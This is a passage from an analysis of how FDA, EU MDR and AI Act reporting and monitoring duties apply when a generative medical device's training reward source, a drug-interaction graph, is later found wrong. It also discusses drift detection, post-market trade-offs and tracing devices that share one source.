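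### Whether a wrong source is reportable

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* notes. They must also handle complaints and report some corrections to devices on sale. The MDR and the AI Act impose similar duties. The table covers two cases in which no patient is known to have been harmed. In the first, the company knows only that its source was wrong. In the second, the device has also given dangerous advice in the company's tests.

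| Duty | Trigger and deadline | Source wrong, program not tested | Test shows dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA complaint handling | Someone alleges a deficiency in the device; prompt review | No | Only if someone complains, but the company's corrective-action procedure applies |
| FDA adverse event report | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurs; 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Probably not | Probably |
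| FDA report of a correction or removal | The company acts to reduce a risk to health; 10 working days | No | Yes, once it acts |
| MDR post-market surveillance | Continuous | Yes | Yes |
| MDR serious incident report | A fault that led or might lead to death or serious harm; 15 days at most | Probably not | Arguable |
| MDR field safety corrective action | The company acts to reduce the risk of a serious incident; normally reported before it acts | No | Yes, once it decides to act |
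| AI Act Article 72 monitoring (from August 2028) | Continuous | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act serious incident report (from August 2028) | For medical devices, only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | No | No |

American reporting duties depend on information about the device. A publisher's notice of a corrected entry isn't a complaint, because it doesn't mention the program. The company's own test results are covered, because the adverse event rule applies to information from any source. A company that tests its program after a retraction may therefore have to report a malfunction, while a competitor that doesn't test has nothing to report.

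The company might also deny that the program malfunctioned. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the program gives the advice the company trained it to give. That defence is weak if the instructions describe the advice as "in line with current guidelines" and stronger if they describe it as based on guidelines as of September 2025. The wording also matters in Europe, where inadequate information from the manufacturer can itself count as an incident. A reviewer should check this wording before the program goes on sale.

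The company also cannot easily avoid a correction report by calling the retraining an improvement. The FDA distinguishes improvements from recalls, but the duty to report a correction depends on whether the company made the change to reduce a risk to health.

The MDR gives the company a clearer duty to find the problem. The company's surveillance plan must cover specialist literature and databases, and makers of class IIb and III devices must update a safety report at least once a year. The company should therefore notice the retraction and reconsider the program's benefits and risks, even if no doctor has complained.

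From August 2028, Article 72 of the AI Act will also require providers to check that their systems still comply with the Act, including its rules on training data. Article 20 requires them to correct any system they have reason to think doesn't comply. Together, these articles come closest to a rule that a wrong source could trigger by itself. But the company could answer that its data were as free of errors as possible in 2025, and a court might agree.

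### Why a stable program can escape monitoring

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, as summarised by Wilson Sonsini, describes three ways to check a generative device in use. The company could repeat its benchmark tests on a schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model. Independent clinicians could assess samples of real questions and answers. Software could monitor for drift, meaning a loss of performance linked to changes in the patients, the data or the model's components.

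Drift detection compares recent data with a baseline, so it suits a scan-reading program when the hospital has bought a new scanner. But if the vasculitis program suggested avacopan in 30 percent of relevant cases in both May and September, the software would raise no alarm, even though the figure should have fallen after the retraction.

RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that an earlier FDA request for comment listed changes in clinical practice among the causes of drift. To detect such a change, the software has to measure something that responds to it, such as doctors' decisions. If doctors rejected 10 percent of the program's avacopan suggestions in May and 60 percent in September, its advice would no longer match their practice. This method works only if the hospital records doctors' decisions and the doctors have heard about the retraction. It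 also can't reveal a missing warning, because the doctor has nothing to reject.

Repeating the benchmark would also miss the error if nobody has updated the answer key. Clinicians who have heard about the correction would recognise the error, but only if they see a case it affects. Suppose they review 200 of the anticoagulant program's answers each month, and a corrected entry affects one case in 5,000. They would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing an affected case in a month and a 38 percent chance in a year. A pharmacist who had heard about the correction could test the program on it in an afternoon.

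The FDA could therefore make a correction to the reward source another event that triggers a new benchmark. The paper also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring, and Hall Render notes that someone would have to evaluate those agents too. An agent could compare the program's answers with the newest graph release and find warnings that the January release lacked.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

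The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics supports this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It also argues that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted.

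The avacopan case supports part of that argument. A premarket test in 2025 would probably have marked the suggestion correct, because the graders would have relied on the same recommendations as the rubrics. But more premarket evidence wouldn't have removed the need for monitoring. Every company needs this kind of monitoring, so doing it can't justify a lighter application.

If a company relies on monitoring after sale to find errors that could have been found earlier, patients are exposed to those errors in the meantime. For example, a missing warning that matters in 200 cases a year would affect about 100 patients if monitoring took six months to find it, even though one well-chosen question could have revealed it before launch.

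The trade also depends on companies doing the monitoring they promise. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "looser than they should be" and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates.

The trade seems most defensible for questions that are hard to answer before sale, such as how doctors respond to the advice over months of use. It is much harder to justify for known drug interactions. The FDA should also offer it only to companies that have kept records of their reward provenance, since a company without those records may correct the one bad answer that monitoring found and leave others that came from the same source.

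### Several devices with the same source

If five companies each trained a program on the same release of the drug-interaction graph, one false entry could produce the same bad advice in all five. A hospital that used one program to check another would then miss the error, because the two would agree. Each company might receive a single odd complaint and dismiss it, but the five complaints together would show a pattern.

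The FDA's advisers have suggested a central database for errors in generative devices, RAPS reported. American hospitals have asked the agency to adapt its adverse event reports to problems specific to AI, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment managers. If those reports included the reward source and its release, the FDA could group the five complaints by their likely cause.

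Nobody is currently well placed to warn all five companies' customers. The publisher knows who licensed the graph but may not know which products they trained with it. The FDA knows the products but not necessarily their reward sources. If the graph is free to download, the publisher may have no list of users.

Drug regulators faced a similar problem in 2018, when they learned that a Chinese factory's valsartan, a blood pressure drug, contained a probable carcinogen. Several companies had used it in their tablets. The regulators could trace the affected products because drug makers have to name the supplier of the active ingredient in their applications. If device applications named the reward source and its release, the FDA could search for affected devices in the same way. In Europe, a notified body could search only its own clients' files, so the authorities would need a shared register.

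Until regulators collect this information, companies can use the graph's licence to require its publisher to send urgent corrections to every company with a device trained on the graph, including those that no longer subscribe. Otherwise, a company that cancelled its subscription after training might never learn that an entry was wrong, even though its program was still giving doctors advice based on that entry.
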